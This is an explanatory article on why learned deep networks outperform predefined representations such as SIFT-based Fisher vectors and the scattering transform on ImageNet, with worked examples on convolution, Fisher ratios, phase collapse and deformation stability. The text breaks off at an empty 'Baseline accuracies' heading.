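# Why learned deep networks outperform predefined representations on ImageNet, and where the gap comes from

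## Background: image classification with fixed and learned features

Image classification is the task of assigning an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "goldfish" or "container ship". Most systems first compute a *representation*, a list of numbers derived from the pixels. They then pass it to a *classifier*, which scores each class and returns the highest-scoring one.

In a *predefined* or *fixed* representation, people choose the filters and operations in advance from what they know about images, and training does not change them. In a *learned* representation, the weights usually start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them using example images. This procedure is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Deep neural networks learn their representations this way.

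Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, put the difference into one formula. A model with fixed features computes

$$z(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_j\,\phi_j(x),$$

where $x$ is the image, each $\phi_j(x)$ is a feature (one entry of the representation), and $W_j$ is the weight on that feature. Training sets the $W_j$ and leaves the $\phi_j$ alone. A deep network changes the $\phi_j$ as well. So a system with a fixed representation still learns something, namely how much each feature counts for each class.

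Learning features instead of fixing them in advance improves classification accuracy only a little on simple images, but a great deal on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Researchers have spent years trying to find out why.

### Three image sets

Three collections carry most of the comparisons.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | handwritten digits, grey | small colour photographs | colour photographs from the web |
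| Size in pixels | 28×28 | 32×32 | varies; networks often take a 224×224 crop |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |
| Training images per class | about 6,000 | 5,000 | 732 to 1,300 |
| Held-out images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 validation, 100,000 test |

MNIST is the easiest dataset. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, scaled every digit to a common size and centred it, which removes much of the variation in position before classification. CIFAR-10 contains images of real objects in ten non-overlapping classes, which Krizhevsky lists in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

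The full ImageNet is much larger than the set in the table, with over 14 million images in 21,841 categories. "ImageNet 2012", or ImageNet-1k, is the subset that the organisers of a yearly competition chose. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how they built it. They entered the names of each category into image search engines, in several languages, and paid online workers to confirm that each candidate picture contained the object. They encouraged the workers to accept pictures even if the scene was cluttered, there were several objects in view, or the object was partly hidden. They also included 120 breeds of dog. The set is hard to classify because pictures can look very different within a class and nearly the same across two classes. It also has fewer examples of each class than either of the small sets.

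ImageNet's labels contain errors. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images and found five mistakes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set and found that about 12% of the labels are wrong, including 3.8% of images that show no object from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images contain objects from several classes. But with the corrected labels, the accuracy of the supervised models they tested rose by at most 1.2 percentage points. A difference of that size matters when comparing two modern networks half a point apart, but much less for a gap of tens of points.

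### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is the labelled one. *Top-5 accuracy* is the share for which the labelled class is among the five highest-scoring. The competition adopted the more lenient top-5 measure because each image has only one label, even if it shows several objects. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of an image labelled "strawberry" that shows a strawberry and an apple. An algorithm can't determine from the image which of the two is the label, so it may return both.

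With 1,000 classes, random guessing gives 0.1% top-1 accuracy and 0.5% top-5 accuracy. Many papers report error, which is 100% minus accuracy. Most figures come from the 50,000 validation images because the organisers withhold the test labels. For instance, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) used the validation set as its test set in most experiments. According to Volkov and colleagues, top-1 accuracy on the validation set is still the most reported number in visual recognition. The best model they tested reaches about 91%.

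Results from the ImageNet competition also made the gap clear. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. In 2012, a University of Toronto team won with AlexNet, a deep network with 60 million weights. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A year later, the vast majority of entries were deep networks.

### What a convolutional network computes

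AlexNet is a *convolutional network*, and a very small one is easy to work through by hand. Take a single row of six grey pixels, with a bright bar two pixels wide on a dark ground:

0 0 1 1 0 0

A *spatial filter* is a small array of weights that combines values at neighbouring positions. Sliding the filter (−1, +1) along a row of six pixels subtracts each pixel from the one to its right, giving five numbers. This operation is called a convolution. The opposite filter, (+1, −1), gives five more numbers. Each list of five is a *channel*, a map that records one feature at every position. A *non-linearity* then transforms each number. The most common is the rectifier, or ReLU, $\rho(a)=\max(a,0)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

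| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A, filter (−1, +1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Channel B, filter (+1, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A after the ReLU | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B after the ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After this one layer, channel A marks where the row turns from dark to bright, and channel B marks where it turns from bright to dark.

A second layer can detect the bar. It uses a spatial filter to shift the values in B two positions to the left, so that both edges of the bar land on position 2. It then adds the two channels, which gives 0 2 0 0 0, subtracts 1 everywhere, and applies the ReLU again, which gives 0 1 0 0 0. The output is positive only where a bar of width two begins. For the row 0 0 1 1 1 1, which has one edge and no bar, the sum never exceeds 1, so the output is zero.

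In the second layer, the shift combined positions within a channel, and the addition combined channels at a position. The addition is *channel mixing*, also called a 1×1 convolution. In general, channel mixing uses a matrix to turn the list of channel values at one position into a new list, and the same matrix applies at every position. With 256 input channels and 2,048 output channels, the matrix has 524,288 weights.

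In an ordinary network each filter does both jobs at once. Mallat (2016), in *Understanding deep convolutional networks*, writes a layer as

$$x_j(u,k') = \rho\Big(\sum_k \big(x_{j-1}(\cdot,k) \star w_{j,k'}(\cdot,k)\big)(u)\Big).$$

Here $u$ is the position, $k$ runs over the channels of the layer below, $k'$ is the new channel, and $\star$ is convolution. The sum over $k$ mixes the channels. Without it, each channel would split into more and more branches that never combine. The *scattering transform*, the main fixed representation in this literature, has this branching structure, with filters chosen on mathematical grounds.

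*Subsampling* an image keeps only every second position in each direction, so four rounds reduce a 224×224 image to a 14×14 grid. *Depth* is the number of layers. After each subsampling, a filter of the same width covers about twice as much of the original image in each direction, so early layers can respond only to small details, while a number in a late layer may depend on most of the image.

Training adjusts all the $w$ and the classifier together to lower the error on the training images. According to Mallat, good performance usually requires several hundred examples per class, which ImageNet provides.

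### Linear and multilayer classifiers

A *linear classifier* computes $W\Phi(x)+b$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the representation, $W$ has one row of weights per class, and $b$ adds a constant to each score. It can combine features only through weighted sums. A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) adds one or more hidden layers between the representation and the linear classifier, each a learned matrix followed by a non-linearity.

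An MLP can separate classes that a linear classifier cannot, even when the representation has a single entry $u$. Suppose $u$ is −1 or 1 for images of class A, and −3 or 3 for images of class B. A linear classifier can only choose a cutoff and assign everything on one side of it to A, so it gets at least one of the four values wrong. An MLP can compute $\rho(u)+\rho(-u)=|u|$ in its hidden layer. This gives 1 for class A and 3 for class B, so a cutoff at 2 separates them.

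The hidden layers of an MLP are learned features, even when the representation below them is fixed, so every measurement of the gap between fixed and learned features depends on the classifier. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2019) reports that, on a scattering transform of ImageNet, top-5 accuracy was 44.7% with a linear classifier and 65.3% with an MLP like AlexNet's.

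### Class means, within-class variability and the Fisher ratio

A linear classifier does well when images of the same class have similar representations and images of different classes do not. Researchers measure this with the average representation of each class (the *class mean*) and the spread of individual images' representations around it (the *within-class variability*). The *Fisher ratio* is the separation of the class means divided by the within-class variability.

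Suppose again that the representation has one entry. Two images of class A give −3 and −1, and two images of class B give 1 and 3. The class means are −2 and 2, and the overall mean is 0, so the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean is 4. Each image lies at distance 1 from its class mean, so the within-class variance is 1. The Fisher ratio is 4/1 = 4.

There are two ways to raise the ratio. Moving the class means apart to −4 and 4 without changing the spread raises it to 16/1 = 16. Halving the spread without moving the means gives the values −2.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which lowers the variance to 0.25 and raises the ratio to 4/0.25 = 16. Doubling all the numbers leaves the ratio unchanged, because the squared separation and the variance both quadruple.

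Suppose each class had many images instead of two, and their values followed a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as before. A threshold at zero would then misclassify 2.3% of images when the ratio is 4 and about 0.003% when it is 16.

Real representations have thousands of entries, and the same idea needs matrices. With $C$ equally frequent classes, and class means $\mu_c$ measured from the overall mean, the ratio is

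$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mu_c^{T}\,\Sigma_W^{-1}\,\mu_c,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance matrix within a class, averaged over the classes. The inverse discounts directions in which images of the same class differ a lot anyway. Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020), in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, use this quantity up to a constant factor, and they point out its blind spot. If all classes have the same mean and differ only in spread, the ratio is zero. That was the situation with −1, 1 and −3, 3 above, where one non-linear step was enough to separate the classes. A low Fisher ratio means that a linear classifier will struggle with the representation as it stands. It does not mean that the information is missing.

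Late in the training of a deep network, images of the same class end up close together in the last layer before the classifier, and the classes move apart. This is called neural collapse. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger et al., 2026) describes it as training progressively disentangling classes that are mixed together in the pixels. A fixed representation has to reduce the variation within each class without using labels. This is feasible for digits because, as Mallat notes, images of the same digit differ mostly by small shifts and deformations, and one can design operations that tolerate those. But photographs of one breed of dog also differ in pose, background, lighting and other objects in the frame.

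### The question

Zarka and colleagues write that scattering transforms are nearly as good as learned deep networks on MNIST, textures and small CIFAR images. On ImageNet, however, a learned network is much more accurate than scattering or any other predefined representation. For this comparison they cite *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues, 2018). They write that the fundamental issue is "to understand the source of this improvement".

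"Source" can mean at least three things, and an answer to one of them need not help with the others.

A deep network learns the spatial filters, the channel mixing and the constants inside the non-linearities in every layer, as well as its classifier. Perhaps only some of these need to be learned from the data. Experiments can test this by fixing one component, training the rest and measuring how much accuracy is lost.

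Someone can know which layers of a network matter without knowing what their learned weights compute. Zarka and colleagues describe such a case, in which three learned layers on top of a scattering transform matched AlexNet but nobody could explain mathematically what those layers did. Knowing the architecture is not enough either. Zhang and colleagues distinguish interpretations that hold for every network with a given architecture from those that depend on the specific weights learned in training, and ordinary training usually allows only the first kind.

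Fixed features may fall short of learned ones because nobody has found the right ones yet, or because no list of features of reasonable length would be enough. Theorists are still working on this question. In *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, Barzilai (2026) constructed problems that a two-layer network learns by a gradient-based method whatever the distribution of the inputs. On the same problems, a linear predictor on fixed features would need a number of features that grows faster than any power of the network's training time. But the inputs are strings of zeros and ones and the classes are logical formulas, so the result doesn't establish whether ImageNet is a problem of this kind.

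## How predefined representations describe an image

Most comparisons with learned networks on ImageNet include two predefined representations, Fisher vectors built on SIFT descriptors and the scattering transform. Fisher vectors date from computer vision before AlexNet. The scattering transform, which comes from the mathematics of signals, is structured like a convolutional network with wavelet filters. Both describe small neighbourhoods of an image by the strength of edges or oscillations in each direction, and both average over position so that small movements change the description less.

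### SIFT: histograms of edge directions

SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) turns a patch of 16×16 grey samples into 128 numbers. At each sample it computes the *gradient*, which points in the direction where brightness rises fastest. The horizontal difference $a$ is the right neighbour's brightness minus the left neighbour's, and the vertical difference $b$ is calculated the same way from the two vertical neighbours. The gradient's magnitude is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ and its direction is the angle of the vector $(a,b)$. With $a=3$ and $b=4$, the magnitude is 5 and the direction is about 53°.

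SIFT then divides the patch into a 4×4 grid of cells and makes a histogram of eight directions for each cell. Each sample's magnitude is split between the two directions closest to its own. If the directions are 0°, 45°, 90° and so on, the gradient above adds about 4.1 to the 45° entry and 0.9 to the 90° entry. SIFT splits each sample between neighbouring cells in a similar way, so that no number changes abruptly when an edge crosses from one cell to the next. Sixteen cells with eight directions each give the 128 numbers.

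An edge can move by up to four samples and still contribute to the same histogram. Adding a constant to the brightness of every pixel in the patch doesn't change the gradients, because they are differences between pixels. SIFT scales the vector of histogram values to unit length to remove the effect of contrast. It then caps each value at 0.2 and rescales the vector so that a few very strong edges do not dominate.

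### Fisher vectors: pooling the descriptors of an image

In *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* (2013), Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues extract about 10,000 such descriptors per image, from 24×24-pixel patches placed every four pixels at five scales. The classifier needs a single list of numbers of fixed length, so the descriptors have to be pooled. An older method, the *bag of visual words*, groups similar descriptors into clusters and counts how many fall into each. Fisher vectors also record how the descriptors in each cluster differ from the cluster's centre.

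The procedure first uses principal component analysis (PCA) to keep the 64 directions in which descriptors vary most. It then models the descriptors with a *Gaussian mixture*, which treats each one as a random draw from one of $K$ bell-shaped clusters. Cluster $k$ has a weight $w_k$ (its share of all descriptors), a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $s_k$ in each dimension. Sánchez and colleagues fit 256 clusters to about a million descriptors without class labels, using expectation–maximisation, which alternates between assigning descriptors to clusters and re-estimating the clusters.

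For a new image with descriptors $d_1,\dots,d_T$, let $\gamma_t(k)$ be the probability, under the mixture, that $d_t$ came from cluster $k$. The Fisher vector contains two lists for each cluster:

$$G_{\mu_k}=\frac{1}{T\sqrt{w_k}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t(k)\,\frac{d_t-\mu_k}{s_k},\qquad
G_{s_k}=\frac{1}{T\sqrt{2w_k}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t(k)\left[\frac{(d_t-\mu_k)^2}{s_k^2}-1\right].$$

They give the direction in which one would have to change the cluster's mean and spread for the mixture to fit this image better.

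An example with three images, each with four descriptors, shows what this adds to counting. The mixture has one dimension and one cluster, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Descriptors | Count | $G_{\mu}$ | $G_{s}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, 9, 1, 9 | 4 | 0 | 2.12 |

The counts are the same for all three images, but the Fisher vectors differ.

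With 256 clusters and 64 dimensions, the two lists together have 2×256×64 = 32,768 entries. Sánchez and colleagues compute them for the whole image and again for its top, middle and bottom thirds, which gives 131,072 entries and roughly records where things are. They then replace each entry with the square root of its absolute value, keeping its sign, and scale each region's list to length one.

They tested these choices on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of about 10,000 photographs with 20 kinds of object. The score was mean average precision, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks the images containing an object above the others. Cluster counts alone scored 46.9%, deviations from the means 57.9%, and means and spreads together 61.8%. Without PCA, the score fell to 54.5%. Without the rescaling steps and the separate regions, it was 49.6%.

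"Predefined" is a matter of degree. People chose SIFT's operations by hand, but the PCA directions and the mixture are fitted to data. The settings above give roughly 41,000 fitted numbers, compared with AlexNet's 60 million weights. These numbers are fitted without class labels, so they can capture which patches are common but not which ones distinguish a husky from a malamute. Labels affect the representation only indirectly, when researchers keep the settings that score best. *Fisher Vectors Meet Neural Networks* (Perronnin and Larlus, 2015) moves further towards learning by treating the Fisher vector as the unsupervised first layers of a network and training fully connected layers on top of it with labels.

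### The scattering transform

The scattering transform filters the image with *wavelets* and needs no fitted mixture. Each wavelet oscillates at one frequency in one direction and fades out after a few oscillations. Its weights sum to zero, so it gives no response on a uniform area.

Each wavelet here is complex, meaning that it is a pair of real-valued filters whose waves lie a quarter of a wavelength apart. If the two filters give $a$ and $b$ at some position, the wavelet coefficient is the complex number $a+ib$. Its *modulus* or amplitude, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, measures how strongly the image oscillates there with the wavelet's frequency and direction. Its *phase*, the angle of the point $(a,b)$, gives the position of the oscillation's crests.

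All the wavelets are copies of one "mother" wavelet $\psi$, stretched and rotated:

$$\psi_{j,\theta}(u)=2^{-2j}\,\psi(2^{-j}r_{-\theta}u).$$

Here $r_{-\theta}$ rotates the position $u$ by the angle $-\theta$, and increasing $j$ by one doubles the wavelength. For ImageNet, Zarka and colleagues use four scales and eight angles. Their mother wavelet is a Morlet wavelet, which is a wave with a Gaussian envelope. It responds strongly at only a few places in a typical image.

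The zeroth-order coefficients are a blurred copy of the image, $x\star\phi_J$, where $\phi_J$ is a Gaussian averaging filter about $2^J$ pixels wide. With $J=4$ that is 16 pixels. Blurring removes all fine detail, and the wavelets have to supply it. Averaging their output directly would be useless, because it oscillates around zero and the average would be close to zero everywhere. The transform therefore takes the modulus before averaging, which gives the first-order coefficients:

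$$S_1x(u;j,\theta)=\big|x\star\psi_{j,\theta}\big|\star\phi_J(2^Ju).$$

The factor $2^J$ in front of $u$ makes the transform keep only one in every 16 positions along each axis. The result is the average strength of oscillation in each neighbourhood, for each scale and angle.

According to Mallat, SIFT descriptors are essentially coefficients of this kind. Averaging discards how the oscillations are arranged within the window, so the designers of such descriptors kept their patches small, about 16×16 pixels, and lost larger structures. The scattering transform recovers part of the arrangement with another round of wavelets, applied to the moduli before averaging:

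$$S_2x(u;j,\theta,j',\theta')=\Big|\big|x\star\psi_{j,\theta}\big|\star\psi_{j',\theta'}\Big|\star\phi_J(2^Ju),\qquad j'>j.$$

Second-order coefficients can tell a single textured region from a regularly spaced pattern, even when the first-order coefficients are equal. For example, a fine wavelet's modulus along a row might be 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 in one image and 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 in another. Both average to ½, so their first-order coefficients are equal. The absolute differences between neighbours, a crude stand-in for the modulus of a second wavelet, are 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 and 1 1 1 1 1 1 1. Their averages, which correspond to second-order coefficients, are 1/7 and 1.

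The restriction $j'>j$ leaves out pairs whose coefficients are close to zero, because the modulus of a wavelet response varies more slowly than the response itself. A third round would add very little for images, so the transform usually has only two.

### Why a small shift changes only the phase

Moving an image by $\tau$ pixels turns $x(u)$ into $x_\tau(u)=x(u-\tau)$. The Fourier transform $\hat x$ describes the image as a sum of waves, and moving a wave displaces its crests without changing its height. For each frequency $\omega$,

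$$\hat{x_\tau}(\omega)=e^{-i\omega\cdot\tau}\,\hat x(\omega).$$

The factor $e^{-i\omega\cdot\tau}$ has modulus one and turns the phase by the angle $\omega\cdot\tau$. The angle depends on the frequency, but a wavelet lets through only frequencies near its centre frequency $\xi$, so nearly the same angle applies to everything that passes. Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, prove that for a filter of norm one,

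$$\big\|x_\tau\star\psi-e^{-i\xi\cdot\tau}(x\star\psi)\big\|_\infty\le\sigma\,|\tau|\,\|x\|.$$

The left side is the largest error at any position. On the right, $\|x\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values, and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth, the spread of the wavelet's frequencies around $\xi$.

The bound follows from the error at each frequency $\omega$, which is $(e^{-i\omega\cdot\tau}-e^{-i\xi\cdot\tau})\,\hat x(\omega)\hat\psi(\omega)$. The bracketed factor is the difference between two points on the unit circle, so its modulus is at most the difference between their angles, which is at most $|\omega-\xi|\,|\tau|$. Integrating over all frequencies and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the bound $|\tau|\,\|x\|\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the root mean square of $|\omega-\xi|$ over the wavelet's spectrum.

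Taking the modulus removes the factor $e^{-i\xi\cdot\tau}$, because its modulus is one. What remains is the error:

$$\big|\,|x_\tau\star\psi|-|x\star\psi|\,\big|\le\sigma\,|\tau|\,\|x\|\quad\text{at every position.}$$

A wavelet with centre frequency $\pi/4$ per pixel has a wavelength of eight pixels. A two-pixel shift along the wave is a quarter of a wavelength, so it turns the phase by $\pi/4\times2=\pi/2$, or 90°. A coefficient of $3+4i$ then becomes $(3+4i)\times(-i)=4-3i$. This rule is exact for a pure wave, and each further two-pixel shift turns the phase by another 90°.

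| Shift in pixels | Coefficient | Modulus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 + 4i | 5 |
| 2 | 4 − 3i | 5 |
| 4 | −3 − 4i | 5 |
| 6 | −4 + 3i | 5 |

For a real wavelet, the bound limits departures from this pattern. If the bandwidth were 0.1 per pixel, a two-pixel shift could change the modulus by at most $0.2\,\|x\|$. The bound is useful for shifts much smaller than $1/\sigma$, which is 10 pixels in this example.

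The table also shows why this matters to a linear classifier. The four coefficients add up to zero, so any class that contains its pattern at every position equally often has a mean wavelet coefficient of zero. Guth and colleagues point out that a linear classifier could then use only the average colour of each class. The mean modulus is 5, and it would be smaller for a class with a weaker pattern, so the classifier can separate the two. Guth and colleagues call the removal of phase *phase collapse*, and argue that trained networks rely on it too.

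### Counting the channels

*Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* gives the number of channels for $J$ scales, $L$ angles and three colours as

$$3\times\Big(1+JL+\tfrac12J(J-1)L^2\Big).$$

With $J=4$ and $L=8$, the total is 3×(1 + 32 + 384) = 1,251. The 384 comes from six pairs of scales with $j'>j$, each with 8×8 = 64 pairs of angles.

Zarka and colleagues get 1,539 channels because, for the first-order coefficients, they replace the modulus with ordinary filters at four phases, each followed by a ReLU. Adding the four outputs with equal weights still gives approximately the modulus. For the coefficient $3+4i$, the four outputs are 3, 4, 0 and 0, and their sum times $\pi/4$ is 5.5, close to the true modulus of 5. Each colour then has 1 + 4×8×4 + 6×64 = 513 channels, so three colours give 1,539.

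The full representation reduces a 224×224 image to a 14×14 grid of positions, with 1,539 numbers at each position. That makes 14×14×1,539 = 301,644 numbers, about twice the image's 150,528 pixel values, so the representation describes each neighbourhood in great detail but does not compress the image.

### Stability to deformations

Objects bend, stretch and turn as well as shift, and small camera movements have similar effects. A *deformation* $g$ moves each point of the image by a displacement $g(u)$ that varies smoothly with the position $u$, so the deformed image is $x(u-g(u))$.

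The modulus of an image's Fourier transform doesn't change when the image shifts, but it is very sensitive to stretching. If a pattern repeats 100 times across the image, stretching it by 5% leaves about 95 repetitions, which moves the response to a different entry of the transform. Wavelets are less sensitive to stretching because each one responds to a band of frequencies whose width is proportional to the frequency. A wavelet that responds to 100 repetitions therefore still responds to 95.

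For the scattering transform $\Phi_J$ with coefficients up to order $m$, Mallat gives the bound

$$\|\Phi_J(g.x)-\Phi_J(x)\|\le C\,m\,\big(2^{-J}\|g\|_\infty+\|\nabla g\|_\infty\big)\,\|x\|,$$

leaving out a term in the second derivatives of $g$. Here $g.x$ is the deformed image, $C$ is a constant, $\|g\|_\infty$ is the largest displacement in pixels and $\|\nabla g\|_\infty$ is the largest local stretching. A deformation that moves points by up to two pixels and stretches by up to 5% gives a bracket of 2/16 + 0.05 = 0.175 when $J=4$. With $J=2$ it would be 2/4 + 0.05 = 0.55. Wider averaging reduces the effect of displacement, but not of stretching.

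A bound of this kind also makes the coefficients move approximately along a straight line as a small deformation grows from zero. A linear classifier can then learn to ignore the deformation by using weights orthogonal to that direction.

Stability requires the deformation to be smooth. *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering* (2026) reports a proof that stability holds when the displacement field has slightly more than one derivative (class $C^\gamma$ with $\gamma>1$), and that instabilities appear when $\gamma<1$.

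A representation should be stable to deformations rather than completely invariant to them. *Bayesian Scattering* (2026) notes that a representation unaffected by every deformation would lose essential information, since a large enough deformation can turn one shape into another. Mallat makes the same point about handwriting, where a deformation that leaves one digit recognisable can turn another into a different digit. How much deformation is tolerable depends on the class, and a fixed representation is built without that information.

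### Is geometric invariance what learning adds?

Ignoring small shifts and tolerating small deformations is not enough for a fixed representation to match learned deep networks on ImageNet. The scattering transform provably does both by construction. On MNIST, that is enough for a linear classifier to do very well, but on ImageNet the scattering transform still falls far behind learned networks.

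It could still be that trained networks have a stronger form of stability. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, measured this. (A diffeomorphism is a smooth deformation with a smooth inverse.) They generated random deformations by adding up sine waves with random heights, and chose a strength that displaced pixels near the centre of the image by about one pixel. For comparison they made noisy copies of the same images, with the noise just large enough to change the pixels by as much as a typical deformation did. Their measure for a network with output $f$ is

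$$R_f=\frac{\big\langle\|f(g.x)-f(x)\|^2\big\rangle}{\big\langle\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2\big\rangle},$$

where $\eta$ is the noise and the angle brackets stand for a typical value (in their main results, the median). If $R_f=1$, the network reacts as much to deformations as to noise. If $R_f=0.01$, its squared reaction to deformations is a hundred times smaller.

Before training, $R_f$ was close to 1 for every architecture. After training, it generally fell to between 0.01 and 0.1 for modern networks on all four image sets tested, including ImageNet. Training on shifted and flipped copies of the images made little difference. A small fully connected network never acquired this relative stability, and LeNet, an early convolutional network, reached only 0.6 on CIFAR-10.

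Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was about $0.2\sqrt{R_f}$. This formula gives an error of 20% when $R_f$ is 1, about 6% when it is 0.1, and 2% when it is 0.01. The correlation between the logarithms of test error and $R_f$ was 0.97.

The ratio's correlation with accuracy does not by itself show that geometric invariance makes networks accurate, because the ratio also depends on how they react to noise. When Petrini and colleagues measured the reactions to deformation and to noise separately, each correlated with accuracy much less than the ratio did. With more training data, the networks always became more sensitive to noise, while their sensitivity to deformation rose in some cases and fell in others. The accurate networks differed from the rest in reacting strongly to most changes in the image and comparatively weakly to deformations.

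The scattering theorem limits only how much the representation changes when the image is deformed. A representation can satisfy such a bound while changing little in response to anything, including the differences that separate classes, as it would if it blurred every image until it was nearly uniform. Petrini and colleagues found that absolute stability, which scattering guarantees, predicts accuracy poorly. They did not include a scattering network in their comparison, so their results do not show what its $R_f$ would be.

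*How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues, 2022) examines two possible mechanisms for this loss. *Spatial pooling* averages neighbouring positions, as $\phi_J$ does in scattering. *Channel pooling* combines channels whose filters are transformed copies of one another. If the filters are rotated copies, for example, the sum stays the same when the input rotates.

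To separate the effects of spatial pooling and channel pooling, they took trained networks and randomly rewired the connections between channels in successive layers, without changing any filter. This destroys channel pooling and leaves spatial pooling intact. The relative sensitivity to deformation still fell from layer to layer, but less than in the original networks, so both mechanisms contributed. In networks trained on ImageNet, the filters of every layer except the first had become smoother during training, which brings them closer to plain averaging. These networks therefore learn some of the smoothing that scattering has from the start. Scattering has no counterpart to learned channel pooling, because its channels never combine.

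Tomasini and colleagues also explain why sensitivity to noise grows. Noise values of +1, −1, +1 and −1 cancel when a layer averages them. If a ReLU first changes them to 1, 0, 1 and 0, the average is ½. Rectified noise can't cancel, so it builds up as a network pools over larger areas.

Work on artificial data suggests why relative stability goes together with accuracy. In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) studied data in which each class consists of features made of smaller features, with the informative elements spread sparsely enough that small displacements don't change the class. Networks became insensitive to those displacements at exactly the point where they learned the hierarchy of features. If photographs are similar, insensitivity to deformation is a sign that a network has learned the parts of objects and how they combine, and building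 in the insensitivity alone would not supply that knowledge. The result for scattering on ImageNet fits this explanation, but the evidence for the explanation comes from a synthetic model.

### Recovering an image from its coefficients

Another possible explanation for the gap is that scattering discards information the classifier needs. One way to test this is to try to reconstruct the image from its scattering coefficients. *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* describes a procedure that starts from random noise and uses gradient descent to adjust the pixels until their scattering coefficients match those of the original image. The result stops improving after about 200 steps.

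For a 256×256 image, the recovered pictures were good with $J=2$, 3 and 4, but differed visibly from the original from $J=5$ onward. At $J=5$ and 6, some corners and borders were wrong even though the coefficients were almost identical to the original's, so quite different images can have nearly the same representation. From $J=7$ onward, only some textures survived.

The number of coefficients may explain why the change comes between $J=4$ and $J=5$. The colour image has 196,608 pixel values. Scattering produces 320,256 coefficients with $J=4$ and 130,752 with $J=5$, which is fewer than the number of pixel values. The ImageNet experiments use $J=4$, where most of the image is still recoverable, so lost information is unlikely to be the main reason for scattering's low accuracy on ImageNet.

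But a classifier may not be able to use all the information a representation contains. The pixels contain all the information in the image, yet a linear classifier on them does badly. In the earlier example, a single entry is −1 or 1 for one class and −3 or 3 for the other, and no cutoff separates the classes until a non-linear step takes the absolute value.

Wavelets followed by a modulus provide such a step for edges and oscillations. But whether a photograph shows a container ship depends on combinations of many edges and textures, and the same difficulty recurs there. The coefficients may determine the answer even though no weighted sum of them gives it.

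Keeping information also conflicts with making images of a class alike. Mallat notes that when the averaging scale is small enough to recover the image well, scattering reduces variation very little. Increasing $J$ reduces variation further, but the averaging then also removes patterns that most classification tasks need. Changing $J$ changes how much information the transform discards, but averaging over position still discards it without regard to the classes.

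### Clutter and variation in pattern structure

Zarka and colleagues conclude that scattering handles the wrong kind of variation for ImageNet. Images of digits vary mainly through shifts and deformations, but they write that "variabilities of pattern structures and clutter" dominate in complex image sets.

*Clutter* is everything in an image that is unrelated to its class. One photograph may show a dog on a lawn and another a dog on a sofa. No small deformation turns the lawn into the sofa, and the scattering coefficients describe the background as faithfully as the dog. *Pattern structure* is how the object itself is composed. Two container ships may carry different numbers of containers in different arrangements, and no smooth displacement of pixels turns one ship into the other.

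Designers could build in invariance to shifts because they knew exactly what a shift does to an image. *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* points out that people only partly know the sources of variation in complex photographs, and that it is hard to find further, non-geometric transformations that leave the class unchanged. Zarka and colleagues argue that removing clutter without also removing the differences between classes requires some learning from labels.

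One of their experiments supports this. They trained a dictionary of 2,048 patterns together with the classifier, and replaced the scattering coefficients at each position with an approximation built from a few of those patterns. The approximation was crude, with an error whose norm was about half that of the coefficients. Yet top-5 accuracy rose from 65.3% to 79.3% when the same type of multilayer classifier received the approximation instead of the original coefficients. The discarded part had evidently hurt classification more than it helped. Zarka and colleagues interpret it as mostly clutter, but they infer this from the accuracy and did not examine which parts of the photographs were lost.

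## How large the gap on ImageNet is, and which comparisons are fair

The gap between fixed and learned representations on ImageNet ranges from about 1 to about 65 percentage points of top-1 accuracy, depending on the systems compared. AlexNet is about 1 point ahead of Fisher vectors with a multilayer classifier, while the best current models are about 65 points ahead of scattering with a linear classifier. Differences in the classifier, training data and fixed representation account for much of this range.

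### Baseline accuracies

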